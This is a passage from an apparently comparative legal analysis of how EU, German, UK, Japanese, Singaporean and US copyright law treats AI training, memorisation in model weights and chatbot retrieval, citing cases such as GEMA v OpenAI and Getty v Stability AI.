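Gemini also fetches web pages when a user asks about the news, and Szpunar judges this retrieval separately from training. He considers it an online use of a press publication, which falls within the right Like Company invoked. The technical difference between retrieval and training also matters. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics that advised the Court to be cautious, points out that the system does not generally learn from the pages it retrieves. It fetches a particular article because the user wants to know what is in it.

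The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on the Advocate General's opinion, explains the test he proposes. Retrieval can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Facts are free to repeat, because the right protects the publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news. If such answers appear systematically, the provider normally also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if this use is inherent to its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

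Rijo says the dolphin summary probably does not infringe under this test. Szpunar also rejected the argument, which would have helped Google, that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to a chatbot's use of them. Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find. Schrepel thinks this undermines Szpunar's claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. A publisher that refuses may lose most of its readers, while the chatbot can use articles from another news site.

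The important point for the purpose test is that training and output are still analysed separately. Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar who has written about mining since 2012, followed the hearing and was alarmed by a line of questioning from Szpunar. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026), he asked whether that separation was about to end. The opinion largely keeps it. A chatbot's answers can infringe without making the earlier training unlawful, and a developer that trained lawfully can still be liable for the answers.

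An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. AFP's *IA* (2026) reported that the judges mostly follow such opinions and that a judgment was due within about six months. The Court had not given one by early December 2026. If it accepts Szpunar's advice on admissibility, it will not make a binding ruling on training, and national courts will have only his provisional view for guidance. Rosati, whose work Szpunar cites, told Stockholm University that he himself warns against reading too much into the opinion.

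### Nine songs in the weights

The Munich court had to deal with training directly, because the claimant could show what a model had retained from its training data. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, among them Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on these lyrics. When GEMA asked ChatGPT for them in simple questions, the answers reproduced them recognisably.

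OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, and that their parameters only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It said that users produce the output with their prompts and so should be responsible for it. It also argued that it could rely on the mining exception in any case.

On 11 November 2025 the court rejected all three arguments. It found that the models contained the lyrics, because the matches were too long and detailed to be a coincidence. The court held that a text stored only as probabilities spread over many parameters is still a copy, even though people need a machine to perceive it, as they do with a music file. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the users' questions were too simple to make them its authors.

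The judges reasoned from the purpose of the mining exception. Copying works to analyse them extracts information, which alone does not interfere with the author's ability to earn money from the works, so the exception can cover copies made to assemble training material. A lyric that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis, and it does interfere with the author's earnings, because the model can output it for anyone who asks. The court declined to extend the exception by analogy because it thought this would leave authors without protection against a risk that the developers create.

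OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling is not final. The appeal judges may disagree that parameters can contain a copy. This is GEMA's weakest point in principle, but its evidence was strong, since a model that reliably returns a song's words must hold enough information to reconstruct them. It would be odd if a developer could escape copyright by storing the words in a format no human can read.

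The Munich ruling and Szpunar's opinion can be reconciled. Szpunar says that training falls under Article 4 "as a rule", and the court described an exception, in which the model kept the works as well as the patterns in them. The two would conflict only if the EU court held that everything a developer does in training is mining, including the model's retention of works.

### Is generative training mining at all?

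Some scholars think both the court and the Advocate General concede too much. The German law professor Tim Dornis argued in *The Training of Generative AI Is Not Text and Data Mining* (2025) that the exception was never meant for generative models. Classic mining extracts the information in a text. Software might analyze thousands of medical articles and find that patients who take two particular drugs often report dizziness, and it would find the same thing if the articles were badly written. A generative model also needs to learn how people write, so its developer wants the wording, which is what copyright protects. On this view, training on a novel exploits the novelist's expression even if the model never repeats a sentence of it.

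Defenders usually reply that the definition of mining does not distinguish between patterns in facts and patterns in style. A linguist who mines novels to compare how authors use commas studies expression too, and nobody doubts that this is mining. Copyright has also never protected style as such. Defenders also cite the AI Act's reference to Article 4. Dornis's side can answer that a law about AI products cannot widen an exception in copyright law, and that some steps in building a model may count as mining even if the training does not.

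The text of the law favours the reply, but its history favours the objection. Legislators settled the exception in 2019, before most people had used a text generator, and probably thought of analysis as something that ends in a finding. A court that gave weight to this history would have to separate models that analyse from models that generate. That is difficult because the same general-purpose model can classify a tumour report and write a poem, so the court would again be judging by the end use.

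The IPKat argues, more moderately, that no mining exception covers every instance of AI training in its entirety, and that none could under the three-step test. Szpunar could agree, since he claims only a general rule. Memorisation is a good candidate for a case outside that rule, because outsiders can sometimes prove it and a court can identify the works concerned.

### What remains of purpose

Article 4 works better for general-purpose models than the research exceptions do, largely because it applies regardless of the end use. Who controls the consortium and whether it plans to sell subscriptions can decide its position under section 60d, but neither matters under Article 4. A court can apply Article 4's conditions to the facts on the day of the copying. The exception also can't be used for data laundering, because it is already open to companies.

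The drawback is that the purpose condition now excludes very little, because almost anything a computer does to a large collection of text can count as analysis. Rightholders therefore have to rely on opting out. This may be fair to a large publisher with a legal department, but it is less fair to an illustrator who has never heard of robots.txt.

Memorisation restores a limit on the exception, and unlike the others, this limit does not depend on the developer's intent. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want its model to recite children's songs, and developers generally try to prevent this. The Munich court considered what the copy inside the model does and found that it does not serve analysis. Whether a model memorises a work depends partly on chance and on how often the work occurs in the data, so a developer cannot know when downloading the data which works will fall outside the exception.

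This is less unfair than it sounds, because the download can remain lawful even if the copy in the weights is not, and only works that the model has memorised are affected. The Munich approach therefore does not make the legality of a download depend on an unpredictable later result, which the Hamburg Regional Court had also refused to do. Developers can also test for memorisation before release, whereas nobody can test for what strangers will do later. It is unclear how easily a text must be extractable to count as being in the model. GEMA needed only a simple question, but researchers sometimes need thousands of attempts to extract a passage, and a court will have to decide whether the model contains a copy in those cases.

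Output filters would not solve the problem under the Munich court's reasoning, because they hide the lyrics without removing them from the weights. It is also unclear how a developer could remove nine songs from a finished model without damaging or retraining it, so the court's order is harder to comply with than an order to delete nine files.

The effect on downstream use may be larger still. Under an end-use test, each new user answers for their own purpose, but a memorised copy stays in the model whoever uses it. If the consortium's model had memorised a photograph, the hospital, the chatbot company and the illustrator would each have copied it by downloading the weights. The consortium would not be protected either, because the research exception uses the same definition of mining as Article 4, and a copy that no longer serves analysis would fall outside both. The hospital might find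 another exception for its research, but the chatbot company and the illustrator would need a licence for the photograph, even though they would not know the model contained it.

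## United Kingdom: non-commercial research in copyright, commercial research in data protection

British law has no counterpart to the EU's Article 4, so a company that wants to mine other people's works in the United Kingdom normally needs a licence. The only exception written for mining, section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, dates from 2014 and covers only non-commercial research. Data protection law, however, has treated commercial research as scientific research since February 2026. A commercial developer that trains a model on photographs may therefore count as a researcher when it uses the personal data of the people pictured, but not when it copies the photographers' work.

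The non-commercial condition is older than section 29A. The law firm Stevens & Bolton, in *Fair dealing v fair use*, traces it to 31 October 2003, when the UK narrowed its general research exception in response to an EU directive. Before then, businesses could use that exception. The UK could drop the condition now that it has left the EU, but it has not.

### Section 29A, clause by clause

Anyone with "lawful access" to a work may use the exception. Unlike the German research exception, section 29A has no list of eligible institutions, so a company or a hobbyist qualifies if the research is non-commercial. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives works freely available online and works behind a subscription as examples of lawful access. Rightholders told the government that the phrase excludes pirated copies, and that somebody who pays to stream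 music has access for listening, not for mining. Researchers feared that such cautious readings would shut them out of material they need.

A website's terms of use cannot remove the exception, because a contract term is unenforceable if it forbids a copy that section 29A allows. The ban on bots that Kneschke's picture agency published would therefore not have stopped a non-commercial researcher in Britain, whether or not the ban was machine-readable. The rule applies only to contracts, so it doesn't oblige a site to let a crawler through a paywall or a technical block.

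The copy must be for "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". Training a model is a computation on the work, and "anything" is broad enough to include an author's style as well as facts. This makes it harder to argue, as Dornis does about the EU exceptions, that learning from a work's expression is not mining. According to the government, some developers have cited section 29A for training. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, thinks the section can cover certain training activities but "does not cover the whole lifecycle of AI models and systems".

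The analysis must also be "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". It may serve only research, and the research must serve a non-commercial purpose. Because "sole" comes before "purpose of research", a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to "non-commercial purpose", and that research with both an academic and a commercial goal still qualifies. Official guidance is stricter. It tells researchers to be "scrupulous" in checking that their original purpose is "solely non-commercial", as the law firm Mills & Reeve reported in 2014. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for its researchers, rules out mining for any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. Neither document binds a court, but few universities would want to risk a large project on the looser reading.

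Researchers must also acknowledge their sources unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons. Anyone who copies several hundred million images will probably rely on that exception.

The remaining clauses set conditions that still apply after the copy is made. Copyright is infringed if the researcher transfers the copy to anyone else or uses it for any other purpose, unless the copyright owner agrees. If somebody sells the copy, hires it out or offers to do either, the law treats it as an infringing copy for that transaction. If the transaction itself infringes copyright, the law treats the copy as infringing for all later purposes too.

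### The consortium's copies and the consortium's model

Suppose the universities in the running example are British. They have lawful access to the images and their study is research, but a judge would have to decide whether putting the weights online for everyone is part of that research or a second purpose. The Hamburg judgments would not help much, because German law does not require research to be the only aim.

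The ban on transfers applies even within the consortium. Universities are separate legal persons, so if one downloads the images and sends them to another, it infringes copyright, although both are doing the same research. Each could download its own set, or they could analyse the images on one university's computers, though it is uncertain whether giving a partner's staff access to those computers counts as a transfer. A reviewer checking the results cannot receive the images either. Sheffield tells its researchers that they can normally share their findings and analysis code, but never the copied material.

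Both continuing conditions concern "the copy", meaning the downloaded images, but the company that builds the chatbot receives only the weights. If the weights contain no photograph, the consortium has not transferred a copy and the company does not use one. On this reading, the consortium keeps its exception when the company receives the model, and it could probably even sell the weights if it first thought of doing so after training ended. Mills & Reeve similarly thought in 2014 that researchers might be able to use their results commercially.

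RELX, a large journal publisher, asked the government for guidance clarifying that anyone who trains a model under the exception must license the works before commercialising it. Section 29A imposes no such duty if the model contains no copies of the works. A sale can still be evidence of the purpose of the training. If the universities sign a contract with the chatbot company a week after training ends, few judges will believe that research was the sole purpose.

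If the universities keep the images and use them to train a commercial version, they infringe copyright at that point, because they are using the copies for a forbidden purpose. Nothing in the section makes their earlier research unlawful. If the model has memorised a photograph, passing on the weights without the copyright owner's permission could also infringe. The hospital's research would not excuse this, because the ban on transfers has no exception for other researchers.

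No British court has tested any of this. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the government describes as the first British ruling on copyright and AI training, the judge did not have to apply section 29A. She did decide when a model counts as a copy, which largely determines whether a non-commercial condition on copies can also apply to the model.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*). According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the judge noted evidence that Stable Diffusion's training had involved Getty's pictures, probably in the United States. Copyright law applies country by country, so Getty needed to show that copying took place in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability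 AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence of this and abandoned its claims about training and the model's outputs. The judge therefore did not decide whether unlicensed training infringes UK copyright.

The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. People commit this when they import, possess or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy from the moment it was made, even if it contained none of Getty's pictures, because its developers had copied them while making it.

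The judge agreed with Getty that something intangible, like a set of weights, can be an "article", and that offering the weights to British users who then downloaded them was importation. She also found that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge if the model had been an infringing copy, but she held that it was not one. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes her conclusion that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The judge called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived".

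This ruling rested on different evidence from the Munich ruling on song lyrics, which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. GEMA could show ChatGPT repeating the songs, but the government notes that nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion contained any of the relevant works. A British claimant who could extract a photograph from the weights might still win. For a model that has memorised nothing, the British ruling supports the reading of section 29A that favours the consortium.

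Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' 2026 *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. The judges cannot revive the training claim that Getty dropped, but a win for Getty would make section 29A much more important. If a model can be an infringing copy just because of how its developer made it, British courts would have to decide whether training each imported model would have infringed copyright had it taken place in the UK. That would include applying section 29A's sole-purpose test to training done in other countries. A Canadian university's research model might pass, while a Californian company's commercial model would not.

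If the High Court's ruling stands, developers can avoid the non-commercial condition by training in another country. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not reach companies that do. Large developers told the government that they already train their foundation models abroad, usually in the United States. The government thinks that British firms which fine-tune models on specialist data are less able to move that work abroad. The condition therefore affects small British companies most, and hardly affects the developers whose models most worry photographers.

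### When commercial research counts as research

A different statute protects the people in the consortium's photographs and defines research much more broadly. Under section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, the UK's data protection regulation treats commercial and non-commercial work alike as scientific research, no matter who pays for it, if it "can reasonably be described as scientific". This includes technological development and demonstration, as well as fundamental and applied research, so far as these can reasonably be described as scientific. Public health studies must also be in the public interest. The University of East Anglia's law school notes that the only earlier description of scientific research was in the regulation's preamble, which had no legal force. The EU, whose regulation is the basis for the UK's, has proposed its own definition.

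The main benefit of the label is easier reuse. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the 2025 Act deems reuse for scientific research compatible with the original purpose, so organisations can skip the compatibility check that purpose limitation normally requires. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* describes this as part of a wider framework for research, archiving and statistics, which includes a new chapter of the regulation. Organisations still need a lawful basis, and the new chapter requires safeguards for the people concerned.

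If the chatbot company also ran a photo-sharing service, it might want to reuse its customers' pictures to test a new way of training models. It could treat a real experiment as compatible further use, even if it hoped to make money from the method. It could not rely on section 29A, because its purpose would be commercial, but it may not need to, since such services often take a copyright licence from users in their terms. The wide definition of research in data protection law is therefore most useful to companies for data they already hold. A company that takes photographs from the open web must satisfy both laws, and the research rule in data protection does not give it permission to copy.

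It is much less certain that training a commercial general-purpose model is scientific research at all. The definition includes "technological development", which helps the developer, and has no "sole" or "solely" that would disqualify a mixed project. But a company that applies a known training method to more data so that it can launch a product is not obviously doing science. Running the finished chatbot is not research, so the company could not use the research rule to justify feeding customers' conversations into the service.

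Neither definition contains the other. A literary scholar who counts metaphors in modern novels is doing research under section 29A, which does not require research to be scientific. A pharmaceutical company that mines journal articles for drug interactions is doing scientific research, but section 29A does not cover it because it is commercial.

There is a fair argument for treating commercial research differently in the two laws. Copyright protects an owner's income, so a researcher who expects to earn money can reasonably be asked to share it. Data protection guards people against misuse of information about them, and it makes little difference to a patient whether a charity or a company is studying their records. The argument is weaker when other people will deploy what the research produces. Someone whose face is in the training data may care a great deal whether the model ends up in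 a university paper or a surveillance product. The research provisions cover only the research, so whoever builds the product must justify their own use of personal data.

### Should the exception be wider?

The 2025 Act also required the government to report on copyright and AI, which it did on 18 March 2026. An earlier attempt at a broad exception had failed to become law. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) argued that the narrow British rule put the country at a competitive disadvantage. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government preferred an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's Article 4. Only 3% of respondents supported it, and 81% wanted licensing in all cases. Many of the 11,520 responses followed templates circulated by interested organisations, so the figures reflect how well creators mobilised rather than what the public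 thinks. In its report, the government no longer preferred the opt-out exception.

Research libraries want section 29A to be broader. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked for an exception that stays open to everyone and reflects how people now do research, including partnerships with companies, peer review and accuracy checking. Partnerships with companies conflict with the non-commercial condition, while peer review and accuracy checking conflict with the ban on transfers. Copyright scholars Emily Hudson and James Parish suggested clarifying or expanding the research exceptions to support the advancement of knowledge, but not the production of look-alike essays and images.

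AI developers mostly asked for broader exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a broad exception with no opt-out, which would leave little need for section 29A. Google preferred a modified opt-out together with a specific exception for research. Another developer, which the government does not name, proposed an exception for commercial research.

Creators' groups opposed any broad new exception. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". But few rightholders wanted to cut section 29A back, because they already considered it narrow. They worried about misuse, and the clearest example was RELX's request for guidance on commercialised models.

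CREATe proposed a compromise in which developers would be free to do research and development but would have to get licences and be transparent when a product enters the market. This has the advantage of charging for the use that earns money, but by then the developer has finished copying. It would have to find and pay the owners of hundreds of millions of images for a model that it cannot easily untrain, and the owners would know this when they negotiated. If the consortium gives the weights away and the chatbot company brings them to market, the rule would also have to make the company pay for copies it never made.

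The government is considering a different, "focused" exception for science and research. It might allow copying to develop or use a model as an analytical tool, but not to generate content that competes with the works. A British laboratory could fine-tune an existing model on research papers, and the government mentions new commercial applications as a possible result, so the non-commercial condition might matter less than it does now. The government says the exception would not cover training general-purpose models. The consortium could be worse off after this change. Its research may well qualify under section 29A today, but its model generates images as well as describing them, and under a focused exception that capability could count against it whatever the universities wanted to learn.

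Section 29A remains in force unchanged, and the government has promised only to gather more evidence. In August 2026 it told supporters of Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* that it would look at best practice on disclosing training data as part of a review of how creators control their work. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Her six questions covered digital replicas, labelling, licensing and creators' control over their work, but not research.

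## Japan and Singapore: exemptions that turn on the kind of use

Japan and Singapore have no equivalent of section 29A's non-commercial condition, so a company there may copy works for analysis on the same terms as a university. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act applies only if the copying is not meant to let anyone enjoy the works themselves. Singapore allows copying for computational analysis, whatever the analysis is for, but forbids using the copies for anything except that analysis.

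### Use without enjoyment

Japan adopted the world's first text and data mining (TDM) exception in 2009, according to law professor Tatsuhiro Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. In 2018 the legislature replaced it with the broader Article 30-4. Anyone may now use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, unless their purpose is to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses or let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis among the qualifying uses. The exemption does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

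AXIES, a Japanese association that advises universities on information technology, defines "enjoyment" here as deriving intellectual or mental satisfaction from viewing or hearing a work. Someone who copies a manga to read it wants to enjoy it in this sense, but a company that copies it so that its software can measure how artists lay out their panels does not, even if it plans to sell the software. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association (JPAA) confirms in *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025) that the article covers commercial machine learning.

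Ota and Sasaki (2025) compared Article 30-4 with its foreign counterparts in a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*. Japanese law, unlike British, EU and Singaporean law, does not require lawful access to the works, so they think a developer may analyse articles obtained by getting around a paywall, or even music from a pirated CD. Article 30-4 also covers transfers that are necessary for somebody's analysis. A consortium in Japan could therefore send its images to another university, which section 29A forbids. Ueno adds that rightholders cannot opt out, and has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning".

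The legislature allowed these uses because it thought they do not normally harm copyright owners. A program that counts the words in a novel does not take readers away from the author, unlike a pirated copy that someone might read instead of buying the book.

### When a developer has two purposes

Image generators made that reasoning harder to accept, because they can use what they learn from drawings to make more drawings. In March 2024 a subcommittee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, published *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* ("General Understanding on AI and Copyright"). Nearly 25,000 people and organisations had commented on a draft of this guidance. The agency's copyright division explains in the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* that the subcommittee wanted to address public concerns without waiting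 for court rulings. The guidance does not bind judges, and the subcommittee plans to revise it as cases accumulate.

Its main conclusion about training is that Article 30-4 does not apply if the developer has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analysis. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* reports that most Japanese academics and practitioners agree, even if enjoyment is only a secondary motive. Article 30-4 has no word like "solely", but on this reading it works like a sole-purpose test. A developer may have several aims, as long as none is to let people enjoy the copied works.

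Some Japanese specialists object that the statute lists analysis as a use without enjoyment, so all analysis should qualify. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, finds the subcommittee's reading understandable because a separate provision, Article 47-5, covers services that analyse works and also show small parts of them. A plagiarism checker, for example, may display the passage that a student copied. A developer that wants its system to output parts of the originals has to meet that article's stricter conditions.

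Developers rarely say that they want to reproduce other people's drawings, so a court would often have to infer their purpose from the model's outputs. According to the guidance, a few outputs that match training works are not normally enough to show an enjoyment purpose. If a model produces such matches "remarkably frequently", this may be one sign that its developer had that purpose during training. The subcommittee added "remarkably" to the December 2023 draft after Ueno warned that companies might otherwise feel obliged to prevent even frequent matches. A model's outputs are evidence of the developer's aim during training, so a stranger's later use of the model does not change that aim.

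### A broad model and one illustrator

Suppose a company in Tokyo downloads a billion captioned pictures and trains an image generator that it will sell to advertising agencies. Article 30-4 exempts the training because the company does not intend to show anyone the originals. People will enjoy the generator's pictures, but the article concerns enjoyment of the expression in the copied works. If the model has memorised a few pictures and occasionally outputs one, the exemption probably still covers the training, but the output can infringe. AXIES explains that under the guidance, a copyright owner who proves that a work was in the training data can generally use that to show that a similar output derives from it, even if the user had never seen the work.

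A second company fine-tunes the finished model on 300 drawings by one illustrator so that customers can get pictures that reproduce her characters and compositions without paying her. Her drawings are still data for analysis, and the computation is much the same as before, but the exemption does not apply because the company also wants people to enjoy her original expression. Unless she agrees or another exception applies, the company infringes her copyright when it copies the drawings for training, even before any infringing picture appears. The guidance adds that fine-tuning on a small amount of data may have an enjoyment purpose even without a deliberate plan to reproduce that data.

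The case is harder if the second company only wants the illustrator's style, such as her pale colours and loose outlines, for pictures of new subjects. Copyright does not protect style, but according to a summary sheet of the guidance, *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, fine-tuning only on one creator's works may count as an attempt to enjoy the creative expression that those works share. A court would have to decide whether the features the model picks up are unprotected style or protected expression.

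The illustrator could also argue that the company unreasonably prejudices her interests, because its cheap imitations replace her commissions. The subcommittee's prevailing view was that lost demand does not count if the imitations contain none of her original expression. Some members disagreed, arguing that the interests protected by this condition need not be the same as the damage caused by infringement. After repeated redrafting, the main text recorded their opinion, and Ueno says it includes no other dissenting opinion.

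Ueno sides with the majority, partly because he fears that the minority's reading would discourage specialised models. He also compares the imitations to reverse engineering, in which a programmer studies a competitor's software to learn how it works. Nobody doubts that Article 30-4 covers this, although the programmer may go on to build a rival product. The comparison is good, because in both cases the newcomer takes ideas that copyright leaves free. But the minority has a point, because the condition about unreasonable prejudice would add little to ordinary copyright law if it only excluded harm from outputs that already infringe.

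Everyone on the subcommittee agreed that if a company sells a database designed for analysis, a developer may not copy it for training without paying. This would count as prejudice because the developer would be taking the very thing that the company sells. The guidance extends this to publishers that offer their articles through a paid data service, so a developer that avoids the fee by scraping the same articles from the public website may lose the exemption. Ueno stresses that this protects only the copyright in the database, not the copyright in each article, and that the database must show creativity in how its maker selected or arranged the material. He thinks a government checklist from July 2024 could mislead creators, since it suggests that they can stop unauthorised training on their works by selling them in a training dataset.

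### Singapore: any analysis, but nothing else

Sections 243 and 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 contain an exception for "computational data analysis". The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) quotes the minister who introduced the exception as saying it would cover both commercial and non-commercial AI training. A developer must have lawful access to the works, which excludes anyone who gets around a paywall. The developer must also work from non-infringing copies, though the Act makes an allowance for developers who did not know the copies were infringing.

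Singapore's section 244 lets a developer copy works for computational data analysis, or to prepare them for it, if the developer "does not use the copy for any other purpose" (LawPlayer, *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*). A company that copies films to train a video generator, for example, may not also screen those copies for its staff. The developer may give the copies only to people who verify its results or collaborate with it on related research or study. The Singapore Academy of Law wants the legislature to also allow sharing with contractors who carry out the analysis on a developer's behalf, which the present text does not.

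Breaking these conditions is not an offence in itself, and the copyright owner still has to show an infringing act, such as unlicensed copying. But the ban on other uses is one of the conditions that make the original copying lawful. On a literal reading, for as long as a developer keeps its copies, it could lose the exemption for having made them by misusing them.

Section 187 makes contract terms void if they exclude or restrict this kind of analysis. The Singapore Academy of Law thinks that even a term allowing only non-commercial analysis would be void, because it restricts commercial analysis. Rightholders can still use paywalls and other technical barriers, but a robots.txt file does not technically prevent access. The report considers whether the law should make such files binding, but points out that this would be inconsistent, because a website's instruction to crawlers would have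 a legal force that the same words would lack in a contract.

The minister told Parliament that the analysis treats works as data points and makes no use of their "expressive nature". That would be a weak justification for an exception that covers generative models, but the exception does not depend on it. The statute's definition includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that type of information. The Academy's report argues that this permits the use of expression, because a program that analyses a novel has to process the author's choice and order of words. It also notes that Singapore's courts may not use a minister's speech to override clear statutory wording.

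### Restricting copies and restricting results

Singapore's exemption restricts what a developer does with the copies, but not with the trained model. Japan's exemption lets developers share copies more freely, but it depends partly on what they intend the model to reproduce.

The consortium could rely on either law. In Singapore, its member universities could share images as research collaborators and let reviewers use them to check the results. The hospital, the chatbot company and the illustrator could use the weights for any purpose, provided the model has memorised nothing. They could do the same in Japan. There, the consortium would keep its exemption even if it expected the illustrator to make pictures that children enjoy, as long as it did not want the model to reproduce the training images.

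The two laws treat the company that fine-tunes a model on 300 drawings differently. In Singapore, if it gets the drawings lawfully and uses its copies only for training, it seems to satisfy section 244 even if it wants the model to reproduce them. The illustrator could sue over the pictures that customers generate, but perhaps not over the training. A judge might avoid this outcome by treating the plan to reproduce her drawings as a purpose separate from analysis, though the Act does not define where analysis ends. In Japan, she could sue over both the pictures and the training.

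A restriction on copies is easier to apply to a general-purpose model, because a court can ask where the files went without predicting what users will do. But most of the commercial value is in the model rather than the copies, so the restriction protects rightholders mainly against misuse of the files. A restriction on results addresses the harm more directly, and a court need not ask how the developer obtained its data or what it intended. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* reported in October 2026 that the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued TikTok's operator over AI-generated voices. The court held that unauthorised use of voices resembling celebrities' can infringe their publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a person's identity.

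### Is training "not for enjoyment"?

The phrase fits broad pre-training reasonably well, since nobody looks at the billion pictures for enjoyment. The U.S. Copyright Office's point about attractive training images still poses some difficulty, but a Japanese lawyer can reply that only unprotected style and technique carry over into the outputs. That reply is convincing if the outputs contain no protected expression, which is more likely when a model is trained on a billion pictures than on 300.

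The description also stays the same over time, because the hospital and the chatbot company cannot change what the consortium wanted when it trained the model. The consortium does not need to know who they are. If the consortium later used the same images for fine-tuning meant to reproduce them, that would be a new use that the exemption would not cover.

The test is a less reliable guide to harm. A general-purpose model may be able to imitate thousands of illustrators on request, although its developer never singled out any of them. A customer could get much the same imitation from it as from a model fine-tuned on a single illustrator's work, yet only the fine-tuning is likely to have an enjoyment purpose. An illustrator imitated by the general-purpose model has to rely on the rules about outputs, which don't protect her if the imitation copies only her style.

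### Creators' objections and the government's reply

Japanese creators mainly object that developers use their work without asking or paying. Ota and Sasaki report that the national newspaper association called in June 2025 for the law to respect opt-outs such as robots.txt. The association also complained that people read AI answers and no longer visit newspapers' sites. In October 2025 the Japan Cartoonists Association published a joint statement asking AI companies to seek permission, disclose their training data and pay the creators who agree.

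The government has responded mostly with guidance and voluntary measures. It set up a private forum for rightholders and AI companies, which had 43 member organisations and had met six times when the Copyright Office described it. One participant has begun to license works for AI use. In 2026 the government adopted a non-binding "Principles Code". *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the code asks AI companies, including foreign ones that serve the Japanese market, to publish what types of data they train on and how they collect them. If a company refuses, the government will ask it to explain why. *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that the government also plans stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights.

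Disclosure would help creators under the existing law. An illustrator would struggle to show that a company fine-tuned a model on her drawings without knowing what the company used, and the code asks companies to disclose this to copyright holders on request, under certain conditions. But the cartoonists asked for permission or payment for ordinary training, and the code requires neither. Without a legal opt-out, publishers have tried to cut off the supply of books instead. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Verleger fordern Buchgroßhändler zum Stopp der Verkäufe an Anthropic auf* that they asked a book wholesaler to stop selling to Anthropic after an American court case revealed bulk purchases.

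The Yomiuri Shimbun sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 for 2.168 billion yen, alleging that it had taken 119,467 articles without permission. Two other national newspapers, the Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun, sued later that month for 2.2 billion yen each, saying that Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt files. Perplexity disputes the claims, according to machine-written summaries from May 2026 in the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). The suits concern articles that Perplexity fetches to answer users' questions, so they may depend less on Article 30-4 than on Article 47-5, under which a service may show only minor, incidental parts of a work.

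## Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta: American courts judge each use of a copy

The US Congress never wrote an exemption for computational analysis like Japan's or Singapore's. American developers rely on fair use, a general defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act, and learn for certain whether it covers them only if somebody sues. The section mentions criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, but only as examples, so a court may excuse a commercial use and refuse to excuse a scholarly one. It weighs four factors:

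1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work, since copying a novel is harder to justify than copying a factual text;
3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the work's potential market or value.

Under the purpose factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

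In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California applied these factors to the training of language models, in rulings two days apart. Both found the training fair, but they disagreed about how finely to divide a developer's conduct into separate uses and whether competition from a model's output counts as harm.

### What counts as one use

A judge has to identify the use before weighing whether it is fair. In a 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that a court must assess each use of a work separately. It also told courts to look at what the copier did with the work, not at what the copier intended. A developer's sincere belief that it is doing research therefore counts for little unless its conduct supports that belief.

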